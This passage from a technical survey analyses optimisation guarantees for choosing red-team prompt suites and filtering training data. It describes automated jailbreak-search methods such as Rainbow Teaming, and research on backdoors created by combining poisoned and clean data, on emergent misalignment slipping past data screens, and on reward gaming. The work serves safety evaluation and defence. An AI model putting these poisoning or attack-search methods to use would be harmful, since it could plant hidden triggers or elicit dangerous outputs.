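Most red-teaming studies measure how often attacks succeed rather than how much they cover. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 (87%) reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful, and only 11 (14.5%) evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

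A success rate is an average, so it isn't monotone. If two prompts both succeed, the rate is 100%, and adding a third that fails lowers it to 67%. The rate isn't submodular either, because adding an unsuccessful prompt lowers it by 50 percentage points in a suite of one successful prompt but by only 33 in a suite of two. If the size of the suite is fixed, maximizing the rate means maximizing the number of successes, which is modular, so greedy selection is optimal. But ten rewordings of one successful prompt then score as well as ten prompts that reveal different failures.

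Automated red teams drift towards repetitive prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies from another model. The version that provoked the most offensive replies used the same word in 78% of its test cases.

Many methods therefore add a diversity score, usually based on distances between text embeddings. Like a success rate, the average pairwise distance can fall when a prompt is added. If two prompts are 1 apart, adding a third that is 0.1 from one and 1 from the other lowers the average from 1 to 0.7, even if the third prompt reveals a new failure.

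The sum of pairwise distances never falls as prompts are added. But a new prompt adds its distance to every prompt already in the suite, so its gain grows with the suite. This makes the sum supermodular, and the 1 − 1/e bound doesn't apply. The submodularity ratio γ doesn't give a useful bound either, because a single prompt forms no pair and has a value of zero, which makes γ zero. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) gives a greedy algorithm that reaches at least half of the best value for k items. This guarantee also covers the sum of distances plus a monotone submodular function. The distances must form a metric, meaning that a detour through a third prompt is never shorter than the direct distance. Cosine distance is not a metric, since vectors at 0° and 90° are 1 apart but the detour through 45° is only 0.59 long. The straight-line distance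 between embeddings scaled to length 1 is a metric and is just as easy to compute.

Even the set that exactly maximizes total pairwise distance can cover the pool poorly. Suppose the candidates lie along a line from 0 to 1 and we choose four. Two near-duplicates at each end have a total pairwise distance of about 4, while four evenly spaced prompts have 3.33. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) describes a related problem in training red-team models. When the novelty reward depends on the average similarity to all past prompts, each new prompt changes that average less and less, so the model can keep repeating the same outliers. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours. This discourages repetition, but a suite's average distance to nearest neighbours is neither monotone nor submodular, for the same reason as the diversity score in *Less is More*.

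Facility location, described in the previous section, is monotone and submodular if no similarity is negative. But it measures coverage of prompt texts rather than failures, and two prompts with similar wording can have different outcomes.

| Objective | Monotone? | Submodular? | Guarantee for a suite of k prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct failure types, if fixed and known | Yes | Yes | 63% of the best count |
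| Attack success rate | No | No | Optimal, by taking the prompts most likely to succeed |
| Average pairwise distance | No | No | 50% for metric distances, by greedily maximizing the sum |
| Sum of pairwise distances | Yes | No (supermodular) | 50% for metric distances |
| Facility location on embeddings | Yes | Yes | 63% of the best coverage of the texts |

### Diverse texts and repeated topics

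Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) report in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that making a model's output more varied by two common methods, a higher sampling temperature and a training bonus for randomness, "only minimally increases coverage" of the prompts that provoke bad responses. Their explanation is that a small set of dissimilar prompts can score well on diversity while leaving most of the effective prompts undiscovered. This is plausible, but they measured overlapping wording and distances between embeddings, not the number of failure types each method found.

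*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It compares sets of prompts that use one template across many harmful topics with sets that use many templates for a single topic. The table shows averages over three sets of each kind, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Diversity measure | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.2 | 6.2 |
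| Sentence embeddings | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| Topic embeddings from LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a safety classifier | 13.8 | 3.7 |

Both text measures rank the single-topic sets as more diverse. A team that selected prompts by either measure could therefore end up with many phrasings of one request. Ding and colleagues also compared two automated red-teaming methods, CALM and RFT. CALM's prompts scored higher than RFT's for diversity of wording (20.9 against 14.6) but lower for diversity of topics (1.1 against 2.1).

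Topic diversity is a better surrogate objective, but it depends heavily on the classifier used to compute the embeddings. With one alternative classifier, the many-topic sets scored slightly lower than the single-topic sets (12.7 against 13.4), and with another they scored only slightly higher (19.9 against 16.8). Topics also differ from failure types, because a model can fail on one topic for several reasons.

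### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. Its most popular version, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive divided into cells, one for each category, and stores the best solution found so far in each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, apply it to red-team prompts, with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, which makes 100 cells. Each iteration has four steps:

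1. Draw a prompt from the archive and choose a different cell as the target.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the target cell.
3. Run the new prompt on the model under test.
4. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the less safe response gets the cell.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against each of two Llama models, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each cell holds one prompt, so this success rate also measures coverage, the share of the 100 categories with a known failure.

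Categories still don't match failure types one to one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this kind of search partly because a prompt that works in one category often works in another after small changes, so one weakness may account for many filled cells. Conversely, a cell may contain several weaknesses, but the archive keeps only one prompt for it. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts per cell.

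If the candidate prompts are already written and each belongs to one cell, keeping the best candidate in every cell is optimal, so filling the archive needs no approximation guarantee. The hard part is finding good candidates, which the 63% theorem doesn't cover.

Approximation bounds exist for MAP-Elites, but they apply to a different kind of archive, in which each entry is a whole set of items and cell i stores the best set of i items found so far. The search changes these sets by adding or removing items at random. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) proves that this version reaches 1 − 1/e of the optimum for a monotone submodular objective with a size limit. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) extends this to 1 − e^(−γ) for monotone objectives with submodularity ratio γ.

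The proofs show that this search eventually behaves like greedy selection. Once the archive contains the empty set, some single addition closes at least γ/k of the gap to the best value. With n candidates, the search makes that addition with probability at least 1/(e·n(n + 1)) in each iteration. The archive keeps the improved set unless it already has a better one of the same size, and k such additions give the bound. Greedy selection has the same guarantee with far fewer evaluations. For 50 picks from 1,000 candidates, it needs about 49,000, while the proof's upper bound on the expected number for MAP-Elites is 156 million.

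Neither bound applies to Rainbow Teaming, because each of its cells contains a single prompt and represents a risk and style instead of a set size. Bossek and Sudholt also show that finding the best entry for every cell can take exponential time, even when filling every cell is quick. A filled cell therefore doesn't show that the search has found the worst failure in that category.

Few red-teaming methods claim a guarantee. Samvelyan, Hong, Zhao, Ding and their colleagues support their methods with experiments. Rainbow Teaming resembles a greedy method because each cell keeps whichever prompt currently looks best. The attack method GCG has "greedy" in its name, but it optimizes a single prompt rather than choosing a set. *ProbeLLM* comes closest to a guarantee because it uses a capped count of failures, but the 1978 theorem doesn't cover its adaptive choice of tests.

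### Random responses and multi-turn failures

Language models usually sample their responses, so a prompt may reveal a failure on one run and not on the next. If we choose the whole suite in advance, greedy selection is still near-optimal for the expected number of failure types revealed, as Golovin and Krause (2010) point out in *Adaptive Submodularity*. For any fixed pattern of outcomes, the number of types revealed is monotone and submodular, and averaging over outcomes preserves both properties.

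But we have to know how often each prompt reveals each failure type, and a single run estimates this poorly. Suppose 1,000 candidate prompts each have a 5% chance of producing a failure. Running them all once yields about 50 failures, but rerunning the 50 prompts that produced them will yield only two or three on average.

The number of runs also changes what counts as a success. One of Samvelyan and colleagues' tests counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful, which happens 19% of the time when each response has a 5% chance of being harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates computed in such different ways estimate different quantities and can't be compared. In their experiment with 100 harmful requests, the average success rate for one response per request stayed mostly flat until the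 highest sampling temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became much more spread out as the temperature rose. A suite chosen at one temperature may therefore be a poor choice at another, even if the average is the same.

Some failures appear only over several turns of a conversation. If a failure requires two particular prompts in sequence, each prompt has zero gain alone, and γ is zero. Treating each complete conversation as one item restores both properties, because each item again has its own outcome, but it makes the ground set much larger. A pool of 1,000 prompts gives 999,000 ordered pairs and almost a billion ordered triples.

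### Unknown types and mislabelled responses

The count of failure types depends on how the types are defined. If a team sorts failures into fixed clusters, the greedy guarantee holds for the number of clusters covered. But the objective may stop being monotone if the team recomputes the clusters after every new failure, because a failure that lies between two clusters can merge them and lower the count. Categories defined in advance, as in Rainbow Teaming, avoid this problem but omit any type that nobody anticipated.

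In most studies, an automated evaluator assigns the labels. Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which one human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successful attacks found, out of 48 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 |
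| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 |

The human labels showed little difference between the two models under test (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation made it look less vulnerable (3.5% versus 7.7%).

These errors are especially damaging to coverage because they follow patterns. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. An evaluator like this can leave a whole failure type out of the count. Greedy selection also favours a false alarm that looks like a new failure type over a real failure of a known type, because only the false alarm adds to the count. In one example published by Hong and colleagues, their classifier gave an 85% probability of being toxic to a polite, absurd reply that a child can't do anything for a parent.

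If the evaluator's labels are fixed, the number of types it reports is monotone and submodular, so the theorem applies no matter how wrong the labels are.

### Choosing prompts as results come in

Red teams often look at one response before choosing the next prompt. They are then following a policy, a rule that picks the next test based on the results so far. Golovin and Krause extended the greedy guarantee to policies. They assume a known probability distribution over the outcomes of all the tests. A prompt's expected gain is the average number of new types it would reveal, given the results so far. Two properties replace the usual ones:

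- An objective is adaptive monotone if no prompt ever has a negative expected gain, whatever the results so far.
- An objective is adaptive submodular if a prompt's expected gain never grows as more results come in.

If both assumptions hold, always running the prompt with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of tests. If estimation errors lead to worse choices, but each chosen prompt still has at least half of the largest expected gain, the guarantee drops to 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%.

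Both properties hold for a count of failure types if the prompts' outcomes are independent. Correlated outcomes can break adaptive submodularity. In an example adapted from Golovin and Krause, either every prompt succeeds or none does, with equal probability, and each success reveals a different failure type. The expected gain of each untested prompt rises from 0.5 before the first test to 1 after the first success. Red-teaming outcomes are often correlated in this way, since one success suggests that related prompts will work too. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) defines an adaptive submodularity ratio that extends guarantees to some problems that aren't adaptive submodular.

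Golovin and Krause's theory also doesn't directly cover choices that change the outcomes of later tests, as happens when developers patch a model between rounds. Samvelyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on data from Rainbow Teaming made it more resistant to further rounds of the same search, so a suite chosen before the patch may reveal little afterwards. The guarantee therefore covers one round with a frozen model. After a patch, a team should rerun the whole pool, including the prompts it rejected as redundant, because one of those may still trigger a type of failure that the chosen prompt no longer does.

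### What 63% means for a test suite

If the best suite of a given size reveals 100 failure types, a greedy suite of the same size is guaranteed to reveal at least about 63. It will usually do better, as it did on Smola's benchmarks. But the guarantee covers only the number of types, so a greedy suite that finds types outside those 100 can miss more than 37 of them.

The guarantee also does not account for severity. A rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one type, so the 37 missing types could be the most dangerous. Giving severe types extra weight, one of the remedies in the previous section, offers limited protection. If the best suite reveals every type the pool can, greedy selection is guaranteed to find a particular type only if that type has more than about 37% of the total weight, and at most two types can have that much. The other remedy, a mandatory set, is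 safer if it includes a prompt for every severe type already known.

Even much higher coverage doesn't guarantee that the worst remaining failure is mild. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied archives of attacks on models that score each step of a piece of reasoning. They proved that the share of cells repaired limits the average severity and the number of severe cells that remain, but not the severity of the worst one. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they reduced the severity of every cell that the search had reached to almost zero. With 82% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 95% as severe as the original maximum. With 96% repaired, it was 62% as severe. Limiting the worst case requires knowing how quickly severity can change between similar attacks and how far any possible attack can be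 from a tested one, and a count of covered failure types provides neither.

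## Filtering and selecting training data

Choosing red-team prompts leaves the model as it is, but choosing training data changes it. The ground set is now a collection of training examples, and the objective is a property of the model trained on a subset of them, such as how often it complies with harmful requests. Each evaluation of this objective takes a training run, so computing every marginal gain is rarely affordable. Practical methods take one of three shortcuts:

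- Single scoring gives each example a score and drops the worst, which finds the most harmful set of a given size only if the objective is modular.
- Greedy removal with rescoring drops the worst example, updates the scores and repeats. It accounts for the examples already removed, but it can miss examples whose removal matters only in combination.
- Representative selection keeps a small set that resembles the rest of the data. It usually maximizes a submodular surrogate objective, so any guarantee covers the surrogate and not the trained model.

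### Two points that mask each other

Linear regression gives a simple example of how the first two shortcuts fail, since retraining takes only one division. The best-fit line through the origin has slope Σxy/Σx². Suppose some ordinary data, including one outlier at (1, −100), give Σxy = 100 and Σx² = 100, so the slope is 1. Adding two points at (30, 0) leaves Σxy unchanged but raises Σx² to 1,900, so the slope falls to 0.053.

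An auditor wants to find the two points whose removal raises the slope most. Assume that no point outside these three matters as much.

- Removing the odd point gives 200/1,899, or 0.105.
- Removing one of the points at (30, 0) gives 100/1,000, or 0.100.
- Removing both points at (30, 0) gives 100/100, or 1.

Single scoring removes the odd point and one of the pair, which gives a slope of 0.20. Rescoring doesn't help, because the odd point is still removed first and the best second removal is then one of the pair. Either point at (30, 0) is enough to keep the line almost flat, so removing only one has little effect.

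The gains from removing each point in the pair separately add up to a tenth of the gain from removing both, so the submodularity ratio γ is at most 0.1 and the guarantee based on γ is below 10%. The guarantee also requires monotonicity, which fails here. Without the three unusual points, the data have a slope of about 2, and removing a point that supports this slope lowers the fit.

If the auditor removes a third point, both methods select the other point in the pair, and the slope rises from 0.20 to 2.02. The gains from the three removals are 0.05, 0.09 and 1.82. Small gains from the first few removals are therefore no evidence that the remaining data are harmless.

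### Why influence scores fail

Retraining a large model after every removal takes too much compute, so many methods rely on influence functions. These use only the trained model to estimate how a chosen quantity would change if one example counted slightly less in training. Summing the estimates predicts the effect of removing any set of examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that choosing the examples with the highest estimates can fail to find the most influential set, even in linear regression.

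One cause is leverage, h, which measures how strongly a point determines the model's prediction at its own position. The true effect of removing a point is 1/(1 − h) times its influence score. In the example, each point at (30, 0) has a leverage of 900/1,900, or 47%, so its score is about half its true effect. The odd point has almost no leverage, so its score is nearly exact. Ranking by influence score can therefore put the wrong example first, even when scores and true effects correlate well overall.

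| Points removed | Rise predicted by influence scores | Sum of the true separate rises | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd point | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| One of the pair | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Odd point and one of the pair | 0.078 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Both of the pair | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.947 |

Correcting for leverage fixes the scores for single points but leaves the last row wrong by a factor of ten. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. If a data set contains c identical copies of a point, removing them all has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio is exactly 20 for the pair, and it grows without bound as h approaches 1/c.

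The opposite error is cancellation, where removing a second point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. For example, a line with an intercept fitted to the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (9, 0) has a slope of −0.02. Removing (9, 0) raises the slope to 0.5, and removing (2, 1) instead raises it to 0. No other single removal raises it, so scoring points individually with a budget of two removes both. The line through the remaining two points has a slope of 0, which is less than the 0.5 from removing (9, 0) alone.

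Rescoring solves this example. After (9, 0) is gone, removing (2, 1) would lower the slope, so greedy removal takes (0, 0) instead and reaches a slope of 1, the highest possible with two removals. Hu and colleagues proved that, for the kind of data they analyse, rescoring finds the best pair under cancellation if the most influential single point belongs to that pair. Under amplification, that point often isn't in the best pair, as with the odd point above, and greedy removal cannot undo its first removal.

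In experiments by Hu and colleagues, rescoring had a larger average effect than single scoring for every number of removals they tried. They tested linear regression on the strength of concrete, logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. These tests compare two heuristics, so they don't show how close either comes to the best set. Rescoring also takes much more computation. For the neural network, it meant retraining an ensemble of five models as the selection proceeded, and they needed approximations to make this feasible.

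They also considered whether submodularity could provide a guarantee. The sum of influence scores is modular and therefore submodular, but they showed that a more accurate second-order approximation generally isn't, and concluded that the true effect probably isn't either. Their amplification formula already shows that it isn't, because if removing one of two copies has a positive effect, removing both has more than twice that effect, which diminishing returns rule out.

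Influence scores also depend on which quantity the auditor measures. For the total training loss, every score is zero, because the loss has zero gradient at the fitted parameters. The Linear Datamodeling Score, a common test of attribution methods, may not show whether a method handles sets of examples well, because it assumes that examples have additive effects.

### An exact method for a single coefficient

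For some objectives, the best set can be found without either property. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the fact that removing a set S changes a regression slope by a ratio, W/G. With β as the original slope, W adds up x(βx − y) over the removed points, and G adds up x² over the points that remain. Both sums are modular, although their ratio is not. This allows an exact search:

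1. Score each point by its contribution to W, and take the k highest.
2. Compute the change in slope, η = W/G, that removing this set would cause.
3. Rescore each point as its contribution to W plus η times its x², and take the k highest again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the set stops changing.

In the example, the odd point starts with a score of 100 and each point at (30, 0) with 47, so the first set is the greedy one, with η = 0.148. In the second round, the score of each point at (30, 0) rises to 47 + 0.148 × 900 = 180, while the odd point stays at about 100. The method then selects both points at (30, 0), which is the best pair, and the third round selects the same pair. Greedy removal can't make this switch because it never reverses its choice of the odd point.

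For a given η, choosing the k examples with the highest scores maximizes W − ηG. If this maximum is above zero, the new set has a ratio larger than η. If it is zero, no set has a larger ratio. Because the ratio rises with each new set and there are finitely many sets, the search must stop at the best one.

The method always matched exhaustive search in more than 10,000 simulated data sets for each of several designs, while greedy removal sometimes missed the best set. It chose 100,000 points out of a million in under 0.2 seconds. Konrad and Kuschnig also applied it to seven randomized trials of microcredit. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect in two of the trials, and removing at most 15 reversed it in all seven.

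In these trials, greedy removal often came close to the largest possible change but selected different observations from the best set. This is a serious drawback for an auditor who wants to inspect the records responsible for the change. The greedy method builds each set by adding to the previous one, but the best set of k + 1 observations often didn't contain the best set of k. In the Mongolian trial, one such shift in the best set left the greedy result well short of the largest possible change for all larger sets in one direction.

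The method requires an effect of the form W/G. This includes a single regression coefficient adjusted for other variables, provided those adjustments are held fixed. A neural network's behaviour generally has no such formula. Konrad and Kuschnig also caution that an influential set may reflect contamination, an unusual subgroup or a real effect, so finding one doesn't justify deleting it.

### A guarantee with an unknown γ

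*Add-One-In* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) greedily selects data for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. A language model receives 20 examples from the set selected so far and 20 random candidates, then picks the candidate that would add the most quality and diversity to the set. This repeats until the set is large enough.

Li and colleagues state that if the language model follows the prompt correctly, the method reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum, where γ is "a submodularity ratio related to the LLM". They give no value for γ, and their procedure provides no way to compute one. The ratio compares numerical gains, but the language model returns only the label of its preferred candidate and a written justification. Without a number for each set, there is no set function for which to define γ. They also allow γ to be zero,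 which makes the guaranteed fraction of the optimum zero.

Asking the language model to rate whole sets would make γ measurable, at least on small collections. But the resulting bound would apply to those ratings, not to the performance of the model trained on the data.

The random windows weaken the claim further, mainly because the language model receives only 20 of the examples already selected. Near the end, if a candidate duplicates a selected example, that example has about a 0.2% chance of being among the 20, so the model usually can't detect that the candidate adds nothing. Sampling the candidates matters less, since the bound for stochastic greedy loses only about three percentage points when each step samples 20 candidates to pick 9,000 examples from 52,000.

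The method has stronger experimental support than theoretical support. A model tuned on 9,000 examples chosen this way beat one tuned on all 52,000 when another language model compared their answers. It also beat a model tuned on the 9,000 examples ranked highest by AlpaGasus, which scores each example separately. These results support choosing examples in the context of others, but don't show that the selected set is near-optimal.

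### What a proof for representative subsets bounds

*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) presents CRAIG, a method for speeding up training with a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for the full data. Training updates a model's parameters using the gradients of the loss on its training examples, so CRAIG searches for a subset whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the same total as those of the full data.

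1. Match every example with the selected example whose gradient is closest to its own. The error in the total gradient is at most the sum of the distances between the examples and their matches.
2. Measure how much a selection reduces this sum, compared with matching every example to a dummy. The reduction is a facility-location function, so it is monotone and submodular.
3. Maximize the reduction by greedy selection, and weight each selected example by the number of examples matched to it.

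For a subset of fixed size, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. This is a weaker guarantee about the error that remains. If the sum of distances starts at 100 and the best subset brings it down to 10, greedy selection is guaranteed to reduce it by only about 57. That could leave about 43, more than four times the best value.

A second theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ, training on the subset with suitably shrinking steps ends within 2ε/μ of the parameters that the full data would give, where ε bounds the gradient error of the subset actually selected. For models such as logistic regression, the user can compute this bound from the distances between examples before training begins, without relying on the 63% guarantee.

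Deep networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and their gradients change during training, so Mirzasoleiman and colleagues use an approximate bound based on the last layer and select a new subset every few passes through the data. Their evidence for neural networks is therefore experimental. On handwritten digits, training a small network on half the data at a time was two to three times faster and gave better test accuracy than training on all of it.

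*GRACE* (2026), a coreset method for language models, also claims the 1 − 1/e bound. Its objective combines a score for how well a subset represents the data with an importance score for each example. The importance part is additive, so whether the bound holds depends on the representation score. *GRACE* argues that the objective is monotone because both scores are non-negative, but a non-negative score can still fall when an example is added, as an average can.

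Even a perfectly representative subset can contain harmful data. If the training data is poisoned, a subset that reproduces its gradient will also reproduce the poison's effect. Representative subsets tend to omit rare examples, whether they are harmful or show good behaviour, just as benchmark subsets tend to omit rare failures.

### Harm that depends on the other data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that an example's harm can depend on the rest of the training set. They studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Poisoned data that had little effect alone created a backdoor once they added clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment with a harmless trait, answering in German, the share of German answers rose from 0% to 72% on inputs with the trigger and stayed at 0% on other inputs.

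Their proposed explanation resembles the regression examples. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears with one task, so the data doesn't show which of the two predicts the trait, and training tends to link the trait to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, shows that the task alone doesn't predict the trait, so training links the trait to the trigger instead.

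The poisoned data alone produce a rate of 0%, the clean data alone produce 0%, and the two together produce 72%, so they are purely complementary and γ is zero. A rule that scores each example in isolation cannot capture this, because the same poisoned example is nearly harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

Developers can test a suspicious data source by comparing a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on the mixture without that source. The comparison would reveal the source's effect, provided that the evaluation includes the trigger and no other source carries the same poison. Training a model on the suspicious source alone may reveal nothing. The comparison takes an extra training run for each source, which is far fewer runs than testing every example.

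The effect isn't universal. Earlier studies mostly found that clean data weakened a poison, made it more specific to its trigger or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and poisoned data they built themselves. One of the models learned the trait without any clean data when given enough poisoned data. Effects on harmful behaviour were smaller. In a test with examples of gaming a task's grading, the share of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

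Screening can also fail because the scores are wrong. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately one-sided stress test in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. A better way of combining scores would not fix this, because the screen's score is only a proxy for what a model learns from the data.

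### Where filtering document by document works

The strongest evidence for judging documents one at a time comes from work on filtering out dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without documents about dual-use biology (research that could also help someone cause harm). Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents.

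Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

Many documents may repeat the same fact, so removing one changes little until the others are gone too. Greedy removal based on measured effects could stall here, as it did with the pair at (30, 0). A topic filter avoids this problem by removing every document that meets a criterion, whether or not removing that document alone would change the model. It doesn't need an additive objective, because it isn't meant to find the most harmful set of a given size.

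This works only if the filter removes every document that scores above a threshold, rather than a fixed number of documents. A filter that drops the 1,000 worst documents can leave copies of the same information in lower-ranked ones. If 1,000 documents contain a fact and a filter catches 95% of them, the remaining 50 may be enough to teach a model that fact. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, which no training filter can prevent.

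Removing toxic text has had less consistent results. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added varying amounts of toxic text to pretraining data. Adding more made the base model more toxic, but made the model less toxic after the researchers steered it away from toxicity. A filter that scores each document by its toxicity would remove all of this text in both cases, even though it looked useful when the model was evaluated after steering.

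*Safety Pretraining* (2025) labels harmful text with a special tag during pretraining so that the model learns to associate the two. The project also trained models on filtered data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, these were sometimes less robust to certain attacks after safety training than unfiltered models. In their own tests, variants of one filtered model didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered versions.

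The difference may depend on what a filter tries to remove. Precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, don't depend on precise facts, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

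For text about AI, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misaligned ones. The paper suggests that the filtered data alone contained too little about AI behaviour in high-stakes situations for the model to learn why deceptive actions are harmful. A method that only removes documents can't achieve this improvement, because its ground set contains only existing documents.

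The size of the items being filtered can matter as much as how they are scored. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, then trained the models to refuse questions about the filtered subject. Token-level filtering made this training more effective, while document-level filtering did worse. According to the paper, the models can learn to refuse by telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic.

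## How to check whether a claimed guarantee applies

The seven steps below check whether a claimed guarantee applies, starting with those that need no computation. The table shows how many evaluations each step takes for a method that picks 5 of an image's 49 regions. An evaluation means computing the objective for one set, and greedy selection itself takes 235 evaluations.

| Step | Evaluations | What it can prove |
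|---|---|---|
| 1. State the function and the claim | None | That the theorem doesn't cover the method |
| 2. Look for a proof or a small counterexample | None for a proof; 1,024 to check all subsets of ten regions | Either property, or its failure |
| 3. Sample nested sets | 1,200 for 300 samples | Failure only |
| 4. Estimate γ | 2,800 for 400 samples | An upper limit on γ |
| 5. Search exhaustively | 1.9 million, or 18,424 for three picks | The exact ratio of greedy to best on that instance |
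| 6. Compute an upper bound | 44 | A lower limit on that ratio, if both properties hold |
| 7. Try other searches | 220 for one round of swaps; 1,210 for backward greedy | An upper limit on that ratio |

Even the 1.9 million evaluations would take under an hour at ResNet-101's speed in LiMA's timings. For a prompt or a training set, one evaluation can require hundreds of model runs or a whole training run, so the steps that take little compute matter more.

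### 1. State the function and the claim

A reader can check whether a claimed guarantee applies by listing the ground set, every term of the objective, the objective's value on the empty set, the size limit and the algorithm that produced the results, then comparing them with the theorem's conditions.

The guarantee in *KITE* (2025) does not hold as written. KITE chooses solved examples to include in a language model's prompt. Its objective is the negative of the uncertainty about a new question, so it is never positive. The paper's theorem states that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best value. If the best value were −1 and γ were 1, greedy selection would have to reach at least −0.63, which is impossible because it exceeds the best value. The usual proof bounds the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no examples, so the theorem needs to subtract the value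 of the empty set from both values.

Whether a guarantee applies also depends on which algorithm was run. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) build prompts from short instructions such as "no filler words". The main text describes the search as a double greedy sweep, but according to an appendix, no benchmark run used double greedy. The runs ranked the instructions once by their separate gains, added them in that order and kept the best-scoring prefix, then made one pass of deletions and one of additions. Such a ranking has only the weaker guarantee of γ/k. Readers can find this discrepancy because a table in the appendix lists the selection procedure, pool size and number of scoring passes for every result.

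### 2. Look for a proof or a small counterexample

A structural proof shows that a function is monotone and submodular on every set, without evaluating it on any of them. Most valid proofs use a few building blocks, such as counts of distinct things covered, or facility location with non-negative similarities. Adding these functions together, or multiplying them by non-negative weights, preserves both properties. Subtracting one from another, or multiplying two together, may not.

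The proof for facility location in Nian and colleagues is a good model:

1. Take a small set A and a larger set B that contains it. For an item j, let a be its similarity to its best proxy in A, and b its similarity to its best proxy in B. Then a ≤ b.
2. Adding x to A raises j's credit by x's similarity to j minus a, or by zero if that is negative. For B, replace a with b.
3. Because a ≤ b, the rise for A is at least as large as the rise for B. Neither is negative.
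4. Adding up the rises over all items j, with non-negative weights if desired, gives both properties.

Every line in the proof of a guarantee should be an exact inequality, so an "approximately equal" is a reason to look for a counterexample. For example, *KITE* has a lemma that γ is at least 1/(1 + (r − 1)μ), where r is the number of picks and μ is the largest normalized similarity between two examples. The lemma's proof keeps only the first two terms of an infinite series.

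The following counterexample, which is not in the paper, uses two examples with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), a new question with vector (0, 1), and the linear kernel with regularization β = 1. Each example alone reduces the uncertainty by 1/11, and together they reduce it by 2/3. The sum of the individual reductions divided by the joint reduction is therefore 0.27, but the lemma guarantees at least 0.58 because μ is 8/11. A correct bound of this kind is 1 − (r − 1)μ, which is 0.27 here and becomes useless once (r − 1)μ reaches 1.

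When no counterexample is obvious, a computer can check a small part of the ground set completely. A function is submodular exactly when

f(S ∪ {i}) + f(S ∪ {j}) ≥ f(S) + f(S ∪ {i, j})

for every set S and every two items i and j outside it. These four sets form a square. Ten items have 1,024 subsets and 11,520 squares. One violated square refutes submodularity for the whole ground set, while a clean result proves it only for those ten items.

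### 3. Sample nested sets

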